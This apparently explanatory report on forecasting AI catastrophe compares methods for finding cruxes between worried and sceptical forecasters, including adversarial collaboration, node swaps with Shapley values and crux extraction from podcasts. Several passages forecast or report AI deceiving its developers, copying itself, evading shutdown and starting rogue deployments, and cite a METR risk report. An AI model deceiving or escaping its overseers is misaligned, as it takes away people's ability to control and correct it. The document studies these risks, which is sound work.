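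The ultimate question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. An existential catastrophe meant extinction, or a collapse lasting at least a million years in which fewer than a million people survive or the world economy stays below $1 trillion a year. Over eight weeks the concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Little of even this small change came from the debate. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said this was because AI risk had started getting attention from policymakers and the public after the release of GPT-4.

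Misunderstanding does not seem to explain the result, because when each side listed the other's best arguments, the lists mostly matched the other side's own. *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2025), published in *Risk Analysis*, presents the project as a study of the "limits" of adversarial collaboration. Scholars in other fields report more movement in beliefs, though not a great deal. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of former participants said that beliefs had shifted, 24% said they had not, and 41% said it was complicated.

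The two sides tested 33 candidate cruxes that would resolve by 2030. The table gives the median participant's probability for five of them, followed by the median share of the maximum VOI.

| Event by 2030 | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| At least three of five named alignment researchers say they have halved their estimates of the risk | 20%; 2.43% | 3%; 0% |
| Two major powers have officially been at war for a year | 11.5%; 2.04% | 2%; 0% |
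| Evaluators conclude that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown outside the lab | 25%; 1.35% | 1%; 0.90% |
| The median superforecaster puts extinction from AI by 2100 at 5% or more | 30%; 0.43% | 5%; 1.15% |
| Top superforecasters are over 90% sure that technology able to cause extinction will exist by 2100 | 40%; 0% | 20%; 0.45% |

Each side's most informative question was whether people like themselves would change their minds. Such a question can have a high VOI, since a sceptic who learns that superforecasters have become worried can infer that something alarming has happened, but the sceptic can't tell from this what it was. The question is a poor guide to what to monitor, because the superforecasters would need other indicators to decide whether to worry.

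The remaining top questions reflect what each side doubts. Many sceptics thought that killing everyone would be very hard and that AI would not seek power by default, so questions about lethal technology and demonstrations of power-seeking mattered to them. The concerned group's questions were mostly about alignment. Some popular questions had no value for the median person on either side, including whether the American economy would grow by at least 4% a year and whether the government would require AI systems to be tested before deployment.

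The third question in the table, about dangerous capabilities, was one of the best for narrowing the gap. If evaluators found them, the median sceptic's estimate would rise from 0.1% to 1%. If they did not, the median concerned participant would become slightly less worried, since years of progress would have passed without the danger appearing. For the median pair, the answer should shrink the gap from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, or by around 5%.

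If each participant could choose their own best question, the median share of the maximum would be 5.3% for the concerned group and 9.5% for the sceptics, compared with 2.43% and 1.15% for the best single question for each group as a whole. Part of that improvement is probably luck. Participants were advised to spend only about ten minutes on most of the questions, so their estimates were rough, and the highest of 33 rough estimates tends to be too high.

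VOI also gives little weight to warning signs that are unlikely to occur. Sceptics would raise their estimate to 1.3% if AI killed large and increasing numbers of people in two separate events by 2030, but they thought this so improbable that it ranked low. Rosenberg and colleagues call such events "red flags" and list them separately. Someone designing a warning system would want that list as well as the VOI ranking.

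### Why a large disagreement may have no strong crux

One reason for the weak results, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the project, is that if a single question could remove most of a large disagreement, the two sides would probably disagree less already.

The study's final medians were 20% for the concerned side and 0.12% for the sceptics. Suppose such a question asked whether some event would happen by 2030, and both sides would move to 40% if it did and to zero if it did not. To be consistent with their current medians, the concerned side must give the event a 50% chance and the sceptics a 0.3% chance. The two sides would therefore need a very large disagreement about something they will both observe within a few years. People who share the same news and statistics may seldom disagree that much about the near future.

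The two sides in the study disagreed about how likely near-term events were and about what those events would mean. The concerned participants gave the evaluators' finding a 25% chance, and the sceptics gave it 1%. If the evaluators did make that finding, the two groups' median estimates of catastrophe would still differ, at 25% and 1%. Rosenberg and colleagues suggest that people may picture different events when they read the same question. Asked to suppose that an AI resists being shut down, a worried person might imagine a system defying a powerful government, while a sceptic might imagine a technicality.

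Low estimates also limit how far someone can expect to move. A sceptic at 0.1% cannot consistently give more than a 10% chance to learning something that would raise their estimate to 1%, because a 10% chance of reaching 1% already accounts for the whole 0.1%.

Much of the disagreement lies beyond 2030. Both sides thought that AI would probably outperform people in nearly all economically relevant cognitive work by 2100, with medians of 88% for the concerned group and 90% for the sceptics. But the concerned group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. The concerned group gave a 40% chance to a set of severe outcomes from AI within the next thousand years, including extinction, a halving of the population and very low well-being, and the sceptics gave 30%. That gap is far smaller than the one for catastrophe by 2100,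 which suggests that the two sides differ more about how quickly events will unfold than about whether AI is dangerous at all.

One question with a longer deadline was whether the economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2070. Its median share was 8.9% among the concerned participants, nearly four times that of their best 2030 question, but only 0.02% among the sceptics.

Several weak cruxes might still add up to a strong one. If ten questions each closed 5% of the remaining gap, together they would close 40% of the original gap. We can't tell from the collaboration whether this would happen, because participants considered one question at a time and many of the events are related. However, McCaslin and colleagues asked seven superforecasters about every combination of four events, including the first four in the table of interview questions above. On average, the seven put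 the probability of extinction at 0.94%. They would multiply that by about 10.7 if all four events happened and by 0.3 if none did, so a few questions together could substantially change even sceptics' estimates. Two of the seven had also raised their estimates about fourfold since the main survey. Working through the combinations may have changed their minds, but so may the months of AI news since that survey.

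### A survey of AI experts

The collaboration involved only 22 people, and most of the sceptics were generalists. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a survey of 111 people with graduate training, published research or professional experience in machine learning. Most of the 1,090 people Field emailed had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. About two thirds of the respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were AI safety researchers.

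Field extracted common objections to AI safety from 42 earlier interviews with AI researchers and turned them into nine statements. Respondents rated their agreement with each from 1 to 5, and their answers tended to form two clusters. People in the first cluster saw AI as a controllable tool without goals of its own, and thought others overstated catastrophic risks and we could always switch off a misbehaving system. People in the second saw AI as an uncontrollable agent and expected advanced systems to develop drives for self-preservation and control.

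Views on whether we can always turn AI off differed sharply by profession. Average agreement was 1.3 among safety researchers, 2.9 among academics and 2.7 among industry professionals. Yet more than three quarters of all respondents agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Someone can accept that a danger deserves attention and still give it a very low probability, as the sceptics in the collaboration did.

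Many respondents also knew little about the arguments they were judging. Several of Carlsmith's premises rely on instrumental convergence, but 63% of respondents had never heard of it or had only heard the name. The least concerned respondents were the least familiar with such ideas, and Field concludes that communication about AI safety should start with basic concepts.

The adversarial collaboration is evidence against expecting too much from that. Its sceptics spent a median of 80 hours on the subject and summarised the arguments well, but barely changed their views. Worry may also lead people to read about AI safety, which would produce the same correlation. The survey's sample is another reason for doubt, because only a tenth of those invited replied and most of the safety researchers came from one fellowship programme. Field's clusters are still useful for finding candidate cruxes.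 The questions of whether AI will have goals of its own and whether people could switch it off are both close to M in the four-node example. But he asked what people believe, not how their estimates would change if those beliefs turned out to be wrong, so he could not measure the VOI of either question.

### Reasons and ways of dividing the problem

A ranked list of cruxes leaves out most of the reasoning behind it. A reader may learn that an event would raise the median sceptic's estimate tenfold, but not which facts or comparisons led to that judgement, so they cannot tell whether to update their own model in the same way. Rosenberg and colleagues did not collect detailed explanations for the ten-minute forecasts. A model like Carlsmith's is easier to learn from because a reader can inspect each premise, substitute a different credence and see how the total changes.

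One reply is that good explanations take a lot of effort, and quick numerical answers help identify the questions that merit it. The team did ask for fuller reasons on a few promising questions, which received about an hour each. A shared model does not guarantee agreement either. Soares and Carlsmith both assigned probabilities to the version of Carlsmith's argument that regroups his six premises into three, and their overall estimates still differed by a factor of seventeen. But those premises came with pages of supporting argument, which a list of questions lacks.

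Hickman, who worked on both of the institute's studies, raises a different problem in *Conditional forecasting as model parameterization*. People build their views from different basic concepts, which she calls "primitives", so giving everyone the same conditional questions can hide the real disagreement. In her example, a forecaster named Arjun has a single concept of institutional competence that covers several crises, while another, Bernice, judges separately how well governments would handle each crisis.

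The usual questions can miss this, as an example with invented numbers shows. Arjun and Bernice both put catastrophe at 10% and give governments an even chance of handling each of two AI accidents badly. Each would go to 14% after learning only that governments had handled one of the accidents badly, and to 6% after learning only that they had handled it well. Their answers, and therefore their VOI for each question, are identical. But Arjun thinks governments will handle both accidents well or both badly, so he would learn nothing new from the second and would stay at 14% after two failures. Bernice treats the accidents as independent and would go to 18%.

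Asking about combinations would reveal the difference, as in the survey of four events, but the number of combinations doubles with each added question, from 16 for four questions to 8,192 for 13. Hickman proposes that two forecasters fill in each other's trees to see whether they disagree about an event's probability, its effect on the outcome or its connection with other events.

Asking people the same questions can still reveal that they divide the problem differently. If no AI system is both highly capable and apparently aligned by 2070, the experts in *Conditional Trees* would raise their estimates of extinction by half on average, while the superforecasters would lower theirs by a fifth. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the superforecasters took this as a sign that highly capable AI would not exist. Asking separately whether such AI exists and whether it is aligned would test that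 explanation.

The arguments in the collaboration differed in the same way. The sceptics stressed that many things must go wrong for humanity to die out, while the concerned participants stressed that many must go right for it to survive. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary noticed that the sceptics left out the second point when they listed the other side's best arguments. Each side had in effect chosen a different chain of steps, one to disaster and one to safety, and none of the 33 questions was about which chain was the better description.

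## Finding cruxes by computation

In the interviews and the adversarial collaboration, people had to guess how far an answer would move their estimates. If two people, A and B, have put their probabilities into the same model, a computer can calculate something similar with a node swap, which replaces one of A's values with B's and recalculates A's result. How far A's result moves towards B's shows how much that value matters to their disagreement.

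### Swapping one value at a time

Suppose A holds the four-node example, whose numbers are all invented, and so puts catastrophe at 8.9%. B accepts the same arrows and seven of the nine numbers. But B gives misaligned, power-seeking AI (M) a probability of 0.05 instead of 0.3, and gives catastrophe a probability of 0.2 instead of 0.4 if AI is misaligned and there are no strong restrictions. B's result is

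0.05 × (0.34 × 0.1 + 0.66 × 0.2) = 0.0083, or 0.8%,

which leaves a gap of 8.1 percentage points.

If A adopts only B's value for M, A's result falls to 0.05 × 0.298 = 1.5%, which closes 7.5 points of the gap. If A adopts only B's second value, the result falls to 0.3 × 0.166 = 5.0%, which closes 4.0 points, so M is the bigger crux.

Sensitivity analysis of A's model alone would rank the inputs differently. The input with the largest derivative was the chance of catastrophe when AI is not misaligned and there are no restrictions, but A and B both set it to zero, so swapping it doesn't change P(C). In a network like this one, swapping a single table entry changes P(C) by the entry's derivative multiplied by the difference between the two people's values. For M that is 0.298 × 0.25, or 7.45 percentage points.

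### Dividing up the gap

The two swaps close 7.5 and 4.0 points, which add up to more than the gap of 8.1. The model multiplies the two values, so once A has accepted that misaligned AI is unlikely, how dangerous such AI would be matters much less.

Banks have the same problem when they explain why this year's forecast of loan losses differs from last year's after the loans, the economic scenario and the models have all changed. *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* (Mei and Lin, 2026) describes the usual solution, which is to replace the old inputs one at a time and record how far the forecast moves at each step. The steps add up to the whole gap, but each input's share depends on the order of replacement. Averaging over every possible order removes this dependence and gives the Shapley value, a concept from cooperative game theory.

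| Points of the gap closed by | M swapped first | M swapped second | Average (Shapley value) |
|---|---|---|---|
| B's value for M | 7.45 | 4.15 | 5.80 |
| B's value for catastrophe without restrictions | 0.66 | 3.96 | 2.31 |
| Both | 8.11 | 8.11 | 8.11 |

*Why did the distribution change?* (Budhathoki, Janzing and colleagues, 2021) applies the same idea to causal networks, replacing one node's whole conditional distribution at a time. It gives the standard argument for the Shapley value, that no other rule meets four conditions. The shares must add up to the total, an input that never makes a difference must get nothing, two inputs that always have the same effect must get equal shares, and an input's share of the sum of two quantities must equal the sum of its shares of each.

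The average describes how much each disagreement contributes to the gap, but it doesn't predict how much a conversation will change someone's estimate. If B persuades A about M and nothing else, A's estimate drops by 7.5 points, not 5.8.

Computing the Shapley value exactly takes up to 2ᵏ runs of the model if k values differ. Comparing A and B takes four runs, and comparing two people who disagreed about all nine numbers would take 512, which is trivial for a network this small. Twenty differing values would take over a million. Modellers can cut the 512 runs to sixteen by swapping each node's whole table at once, but Mei and Lin warn that coarse groups can hide interactions within them.

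If a model is a pure product, using ratios avoids the problem of order. A's estimate is 10.8 times B's, which splits into a factor of 6 from M and a factor of 1.8 from the other value, in either order. The comparison of Carlsmith with Soares in the section on structure used this method. The method fails when a model adds up several routes to catastrophe and the two people disagree about more than one of them.

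### What the two people have to share

Budhathoki and colleagues assume that the causal graph stays the same and only the probabilities change. Two people, A and B, who disagree about AI may well have drawn different graphs. If B's graph has an extra arrow from W (a serious incident) to C (catastrophe), B's table for C has eight rows and A's has four. They can still make the swap by using the larger graph and writing each of A's rows twice, since a missing arrow means that the extra parent makes no difference. But if A thinks incidents lead to restrictions and B thinks restrictions lead to incidents by driving development underground, the combined graph has a loop. They would have to divide the nodes into time periods before they could compare anything.

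Every mixture of the two people's values also has to make sense. Mei and Lin require this of their hybrid forecasts, giving the example of a manual adjustment that is valid only under one economic scenario. For AI risk, the most likely problem is that the two people use the same label to mean different things. Suppose A counts reckless systems as misaligned, while B counts only those that seek power. Putting B's 0.05 into A's model then multiplies the probability of a narrow condition by the danger of a broad one, and neither person has reason to believe the resulting 1.5%.

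### The AI Safety Camp tree

Herrington and eight collaborators built their online tree so that people with very different views could all use it. They wanted a structure nobody could reject, which they call "worldview independence", so each branching divides possible worlds into those where a statement holds and those where it doesn't. There are four:

- AI makes the chosen danger more likely, or it does not.
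- If it does, most of the danger comes from a single AI system, or from several.
- If it comes from a single system, that system has an internal model of the danger, or it does not. A simple missile-detection program that a nuclear power has put in charge of retaliation would be dangerous without one.
- If it has such a model, it expects the danger to occur, or it causes the danger by mistake.

Users estimate how likely each kind of world is and how likely the danger is within it. The crux analysis then compares two people's trees and draws two bars for each node, showing how far each person's total would move if they accepted the other's value. In the worked case from the first section, the two people put the risk from several AI systems at 10% and 15%. Accepting the first person's value would lower the second's total by 2.4 points, while accepting the second's would raise the first's total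 by 2.2 points. The bars differ because the first person gives worlds of that kind a weight of about 44% and the second about 48%. If only two values differ between the trees, the average of a node's two bars is its Shapley value.

A bar can also point the wrong way, meaning that agreement on that node would widen the gap. This happens when the person who is more pessimistic overall is more optimistic about that node. Suppose that, besides the two differences above, B gives a probability of only 0.2 that governments would impose strong restrictions after an incident, while A gives 0.5. B's total is now 0.9%. If A adopts B's figure for governments, A's total rises from 8.9% to 10.6%. The Shapley value for this input is about −0.7 points, so this disagreement has been offsetting part of the others. It is still worth discussing if the aim is accurate beliefs rather than similar totals.

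Several readers objected to the choice of questions. One thought that whether the AI has a model of the catastrophe was basically irrelevant, and wanted questions about how fast AI will advance, whether today's alignment techniques will keep working and whether governments will take the risk of extinction seriously. Another said their estimate depended mostly on whether there is a strong treaty and how hard alignment is, neither of which has a node. Herrington replied that any structure meant for everyone will have parts that are meaningless to some people and essential to others.

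The complaint is serious because a disagreement about a missing node shows up in the results as a disagreement about another node. Suppose two people agree on everything in the four-node example except how governments would respond to an incident, where one says 0.5 and the other 0.9. Their totals are 8.9% and 6.8%. If they use a smaller model without incidents or restrictions, the swap will show a disagreement about how likely misaligned AI is to cause a catastrophe, at 29.8% against 22.6%. They could then end up arguing about what AI can do, even though they disagree only about how governments would respond.

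The tree's preset worldviews should also be treated with caution, because language models estimated them from the public statements of prominent figures, who have not endorsed them. A crux computed from two presets is therefore a difference between a language model's guesses, and may not reflect a disagreement between the figures themselves.

Another option is to let users draw their own maps. The calculator in *It's dangerous to calculate p(doom) alone! Take this* (2026) lets them connect claims with AND, OR and NOT, and add sliders for requirements and alternative routes they haven't thought of. Its author, a game developer, hoped that two people could compare maps and immediately find the exact point where they disagree. He admits he has struggled to build useful maps himself, because he wants to fudge numbers and assert correlations without explaining what causes them. Maps that people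 draw themselves may also have no nodes in common, and a swap needs shared nodes.

### Extracting cruxes from speech

Most people who argue about AI risk have never filled in a tree. *Why They Disagree* looks for the points of disagreement in what they have already said. Its material is the Lex Fridman Podcast, a series of long interviews, from April 2018 to March 2026. Two language models do each task separately and a third compares their answers and makes the final decision. They work through these steps:

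1. They summarise what each guest said about the risks and effects of AI.
2. They break the summary into conclusions, and each conclusion into the premises that support it. They label each premise by type, keeping forecasts separate from current facts.
3. They pair every optimistic conclusion on a topic with every pessimistic one and ask whether the same person could hold both.
4. If not, they look for premises that contradict each other. A contradiction is a "root" if it does not depend on any other, and a derivative one if settling a root would dissolve it.

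The last step is a node swap without numbers, since the models have to predict what else would change if one premise changed.

Of the 9,182 pairs of arguments about existential risk that the method compared, 82% had incompatible conclusions. The table compares what the arguments consist of with where they clash. Definitions make up the remainder.

| Type of premise | Share of all premises | Share of root contradictions |
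|---|---|---|
| Causal claim | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecast | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Current fact | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Evaluation | 16.6% | 11.1% |

The guests disagreed about causes and predictions, but seldom about the many current facts they cited. Values played a larger part in a separate debate about AI companions, where one guest accepted that a chatbot had reduced loneliness but doubted that comfort from an artificial partner was the right thing to measure.

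For example, the models found seven contradictions between LeCun and Yampolskiy. Three are roots: whether AI will advance gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, whether well-behaved AI systems could stop a rogue one, and whether the history of people finding countermeasures to new technologies applies to a disaster that allows no second chance. The other four derive from the first root. The roots are much better questions to investigate than who is right about extinction.

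Two doctoral students extracted arguments themselves from thirty of the summaries, then reviewed the 200 chains of premises that the models had produced from the same summaries. They accepted 196 without reservation and found nothing invented, which is good evidence that the second step works. But the students worked from summaries that language models had written, and they did not check the labelling of contradictions as roots, which the main findings depend on. For 76% of conclusions, the models also added at least one premise that nobody had stated but that the argument seemed to need, on the assumption that the speaker was being coherent.

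The study deliberately does not assess whether the premises are true or the arguments sound, and it makes no claim about guests' private reasons. It also does not measure how much each root contributes to the gap between two people's estimates, which a node swap measures.

The size of a root depends on how the premises combine. Suppose an optimist and a pessimist disagree about two premises, that AI will advance too fast for safety measures and that well-behaved systems will fail to stop a rogue one. The optimist gives each premise a probability of 0.1 and the pessimist gives each 0.9 (invented figures), and both treat the premises as independent.

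| Catastrophe follows if | Optimist | Pessimist | Pessimist after accepting the optimist's view on one question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both are true | 1% | 81% | 9% |
| Either is true | 19% | 99% | 91% |

The same two roots, with the same probabilities, are worth 72 points each in the first case and 8 in the second. Ranking cruxes from a transcript therefore requires reconstructing part of a model, including the links and the numbers. The AMTAIR project tries to extract both, but speakers often leave them out.

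### Comparing many forecasts by one model

Asking a language model for the cruxes directly would take much less computation. Reber, Reber and colleagues (*Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?*, 2026) tested whether models can name the questions their own forecasts will depend on. They had models forecast 59 college basketball games nine times each and 15 events from Metaculus about thirty times each. For every pair of forecasts of the same event, a model then listed the factual questions on which the two disagreed. After merging paraphrases, they compared this list with the cruxes a model had predicted in advance.

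The list of predicted cruxes had little in common with the list of real disagreements between forecasts. For one game, a model predicted that free throws would be a crux, but the forecasts differed over matters such as how often a team had forced its opponents to lose the ball in an earlier game. The researchers shuffled the labels on the two lists at random to estimate how much they would overlap if both came from the same source. The actual overlap was smaller, so the predictions differ systematically from the real disagreements, which makes them a poor substitute.

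Extracting cruxes from a single forecast worked better but missed many. Even several forecasts may be too few, since in the basketball data five of the nine forecasts yielded 61% of the cruxes that all nine yielded, and the total was still rising at the ninth. A modeller who asks a language model once for the cruxes of AI catastrophe will probably get a plausible list with large gaps. Comparing several forecasts gives a longer list, but a question on which two forecasts differ may not have affected either one's probability. To find out, the modeller would have to change the answer to that question and rerun the forecast.

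### Mapping whole scenarios

People also express views about AI in long published scenarios. *AI 2027* describes a rapid race to superhuman AI, while *AI as Normal Technology* expects society to adopt AI slowly, as it did earlier technologies. *Causal Power*, which the organisation Compact published in August 2026, proposes turning such scenarios into maps of linked claims to find where they diverge. For example, it asks what would happen to the decisive strategic advantage that *AI 2027* assumes if adoption lagged behind capabilities.

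The method has two main rules. The first is to break statements into "atomic" claims, each of which someone could dispute without disputing the others. "Humans remain in the loop" becomes five claims: a person has a place in the chain of decisions, gets the information needed to judge, has time to act, has the authority to refuse, and makes a difference by refusing. A critic of the original statement may accept the first four and reject only the last. The second is to make each claim one that an observer could settle. "AI can replace most human workers" becomes a question about whether, before 2030, an AI system will complete more than 80% of a named set of week-long expert tasks without help.

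The first rule is hard to follow, and one of the sample maps in *Causal Power* breaks it. The map separates *AI as Normal Technology* from a scenario called *Gradual Disempowerment* at the claim that defensive AI will become stronger than offensive AI over time. But the explanation beside that claim is about whether adoption lags behind innovation or whether competition between states speeds it up. A reader could agree with either scenario about adoption and still be unsure about defence, so these should be two claims. *Causal Power* acknowledges that its maps will leave out some causal links and put others at the wrong level of detail, and that deciding where to stop dividing a claim is a matter of judgement.

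Compact is building the maps in Radiant, a tool from Metaculus. *Introducing Radiant, a networked forecasting tool for strategic decision-makers* describes a working prototype in which forecasts are nodes, users draw the relationships between them, and AI helps write questions and suggest connections. Early users have mapped obstacles to research in fields such as bioengineering, and consulting clients have used it for subjects including job losses from AI. When Radiant was announced, multi-user collaboration, adversarial collaboration and scenario simulation were still planned.

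*Causal Power* so far contains the method and a few illustrative maps. Compact plans to develop four or five full models with feedback from the scenarios' authors, then add forecasts and measurable indicators, run simulations and hold workshops to revise the results. Until the forecasts are added, readers can use the maps to see where two scenarios diverge, but not to calculate how much of the difference in outcome each divergence explains.

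## Accuracy and cost: crux lists compared with full models

None of the projects described so far has tested a crux list against a full causal model on the same question about AI catastrophe. No one can score the two approaches on the catastrophe itself, either. In August 2024 McCaslin and colleagues opened their main question and four of their most informative cruxes to the public on Metaculus, in a series that ends in July 2100.

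Even knowing the outcome would be little help in judging which forecast was better. In the four-node example, whose numbers are all invented, one person puts the probability of catastrophe at 8.9% and another at 0.9%. If the deadline passes without a catastrophe, the first person gave that outcome a probability of 91.1% and the second 99.1%. Someone who had trusted them equally should then favour the second by only 52 to 48. Comparing crux lists with full models therefore has to rely on indirect evidence, starting with whether splitting up a question helps at all.

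### Splitting a question into parts

A full model is worth building if people judge the parts of a question better than the whole, or if their mistakes about the parts tend to cancel. In the four-node example, the 29.8% chance of catastrophe given misaligned AI is calculated from five judgements: how likely an incident is, how likely restrictions are with and without one, and how likely catastrophe is with and without restrictions. Suppose each judgement is typically ten percentage points off, independently of the others. The calculated figure will typically be about eight points off, which is more accurate than a direct guess with a typical error of ten points.

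Now suppose one gloomy person supplies the numbers, putting both chances of restrictions ten points too low and both chances of catastrophe ten points too high. The result is

0.24 × 0.2 + 0.76 × 0.5 = 0.428, or 42.8%,

which is 13 points too high. Splitting has made the estimate worse than the direct guess, because a bias that runs through all the parts accumulates.

Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, tested splitting questions into subquestions, using questions with known answers. Their system wrote 1,499 questions about events due by the end of 2025, such as regulatory decisions, court cases and hurricanes. For each of 500 chosen at random, an AI agent wrote three to five subquestions meant to be informative about the main question. GPT-5 researched and forecast the subquestions, and Gemini 3 Pro then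 gave a final probability with access to all of this material. Gemini 3 Pro also forecast the same 500 questions from the original research alone.

The team compared the two sets of forecasts by Brier score, the average squared difference between a probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not). Lower is better, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25. The forecasts made with subquestions scored 0.132, compared with 0.141 for those made without. When the team resampled the questions, the forecasts with subquestions scored better in 94.4% of the samples, which is suggestive but not conclusive evidence that subquestions help.

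The gain came entirely from better calibration, with calibration error falling from 0.026 to 0.008. The forecasts became slightly worse at separating events that happened from events that didn't, and that component fell from 0.091 to 0.083. The subquestions may have improved calibration by drawing attention to obstacles. The models' forecasts were too high on average, at 37–42% when only 29% of the events happened. Bosse and colleagues also found that questions about whether a large institution would carry out an announced plan within three months almost always resolved no.

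This is weak evidence for full models. The subquestions came with extra research, most of it gathered two days later, so the improvement may be due to the added information rather than to splitting the questions. Gemini 3 Pro also combined the subforecasts in one step, without a formula, which is closer to consulting a list of cruxes than to running a Bayesian network. The questions resolved within about ten weeks, so forecasters could find news reports and precedents for most of them.

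### The record of the forecasters

Both approaches depend on people's estimates. The most relevant record of how accurate such estimates are comes from the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the four-month contest between specialists and superforecasters mentioned earlier. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports on the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had known answers by 2025. Four of the results concerned AI, and the table shows the probability each group had assigned to what happened.

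| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI's score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| AI's score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| AI's score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more than the experts. All four results probably reflect one surprise, that language models improved faster than people expected. Counted as a single piece of evidence of average strength, they favour the experts by about 3 to 1. Multiplying the ratios between the columns would give about 65 to 1, but that would require the four results to be independent.

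Across all the resolved questions, superforecasters and experts were almost equally accurate. Both were too optimistic about green technology. For example, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, but the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50.

Accuracy on these questions had close to zero correlation with participants' views of long-term risk, so it doesn't show whether the worried or the sceptical participants are more credible about catastrophe. This is not very surprising, because the pace of AI progress is only one of the things that the risk depends on. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey, the median expert gave a 2% chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2100 if progress up to 2030 is slow and a 10% chance if it is rapid. To take an invented example, someone who accepts those figures and raises their probability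 of rapid progress from 10% to 30%, with slow progress making up the rest, would raise their probability of catastrophe from 2.8% to only 4.4%. A forecaster's accuracy about benchmarks therefore doesn't show whether they have good reasons for their estimate of catastrophe, whether that estimate is high or low.

In the tournament, taking the median of many people's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, compared with a gap of 0.18 between the most and least accurate groups of participants. This is a reason to prefer a larger mixed group to a few carefully selected specialists, at least for short-range nodes.

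Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. The rules did well partly because many of the questions were about unlikely events or slow-moving quantities. They are little help in forecasting a catastrophe, because a prediction of no change is correct every year until the catastrophe happens.

### What has happened to the cruxes

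The cruxes that people named in 2022 and 2023 are easier to score than catastrophe. Most won't resolve until 2030 or later, but events up to December 2026 already give evidence about some.

*Deceptive AI.* In 2023, McCaslin and colleagues' superforecasters gave a 32% chance that a leading lab's system would be found to have behaved deceptively by 2030, and their experts gave 66%. The short summary of this question describes a costly incident, but the full wording only requires a top lab to report publicly that one of its most advanced systems engaged in deceptive behaviour. The four break-ins that Anthropic investigated in 2026 don't seem to qualify, because investigators found no concealment. Still, the full wording requires so little that this is probably the crux most likely to have been met already. If it has, the superforecasters' own answers imply that their estimates of the probability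 of extinction should on average have roughly tripled, while the experts' should have risen by about a tenth.

One crux in the adversarial collaboration that Rosenberg and colleagues ran was whether evaluators would find AI able to copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown outside the lab. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot assessment of the agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally. According to URIBurner's summary, *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*, these agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but couldn't have made them highly robust against efforts to shut them down. A crux with only two answers can't record this partial evidence for a yes, but someone with a network can add the finding as a new node and give it a likelihood ratio.

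An important event can narrowly miss a forecasting question's criteria. In the 2026 survey, the median expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models. The suspension did not count because Anthropic had already released the models, but it would still be relevant to R, the node for strong restrictions in the four-node example.

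One crux about advanced AI damaging social institutions defines the AI partly by its score on MMLU questions. AI systems improved on MMLU faster than the tournament's forecasters predicted, so meeting that part of the definition is now weaker evidence of general ability than the question's writers probably intended.

Scoring a crux can also take a lot of work. One of the 75 questions from the interviews resolves yes if at least two of three conditions hold in 2026: AI systems have written three review articles for reasonably well-cited journals without human help, AI systems have written three apps in commercial use without human help, and more than 70% of a group of highly cited mechanical engineers say they could not do their current research without AI. Scoring this question requires surveying the engineers and establishing that no human helped write the articles or apps. Other questions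 require panels of virologists or alignment researchers.

McCaslin and colleagues suggest surveying the participants again once the 2030 questions resolve, to see whether their estimates have moved as they predicted. So far there is only a hint that these predictions may miss a good deal. The two superforecasters mentioned earlier raised their estimates of extinction about fourfold before any of the four events they were rating had come due. On average, the superforecasters had expected their estimates to rise by a factor of 1.9 if an expert panel found extinction-level pathogens feasible, and by a factor of 2.4 if a power-seeking AI system was shut down. Something outside the list of cruxes had therefore moved these two people more than the group expected either event to move its average member.

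### Validation without outcomes

Back-testing compares a model's predictions with records of past events. For AI catastrophe, it can test only parts of a model. Jackson and colleagues suggest controlled trials for some of these parts, such as measuring how much better novice hackers perform with unrestricted access to an AI system. A modeller can compare the result with the model's estimate before using the result as an input. Historical records are harder to use because sources often disagree widely about how much damage an attack caused.

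The parts of a model that can be tested may not be the ones that affect its result most. In the four-node example, an analyst could look up how often governments imposed strong restrictions after serious accidents with other technologies. If the answer were 40% instead of the assumed 50%, the chance of catastrophe would rise from 8.9% to 9.5%. Even answers of 0% and 100% would only move it to 11.6% and 6.2%. The probability of node M, that advanced AI is misaligned and seeks power, can move the total anywhere from zero to 29.8%. There are no comparable records for testing that probability, and a successful back-test of the restrictions estimate would not make the estimate for M more reliable.

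Another check is whether the ranking of inputs or cruxes stays the same when the estimates come from different people. McCaslin and colleagues resampled their respondents and counted how often each question ranked above the others. Among questions for 2050 and 2070, the superforecasters' top crux was whether AI would unintentionally kill over a million people and the world would respond badly. It averaged 6.34% of the maximum value of information, the highest share, but ranked higher in only 67% of its comparisons. The question about developers shutting down a power-seeking system averaged 1.59% and ranked higher in 87%. One person's strong opinion had raised the first question's average, while the second question was moderately informative to more people.

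Even a stable ranking would not show that the participants are right, because they may all have learned from the same arguments.

Agreement between models has a similar weakness. If the numbers in a crux list and a network both come from one person's beliefs, the two should agree even if those beliefs are wrong. Independent teams provide a better test, but Jackson and colleagues point out that when groups model the same scenario with different structures, comparing the outputs is itself a problem. Two teams might agree that an incident matters more than a new law but mean different things by "incident".

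### The errors of each approach

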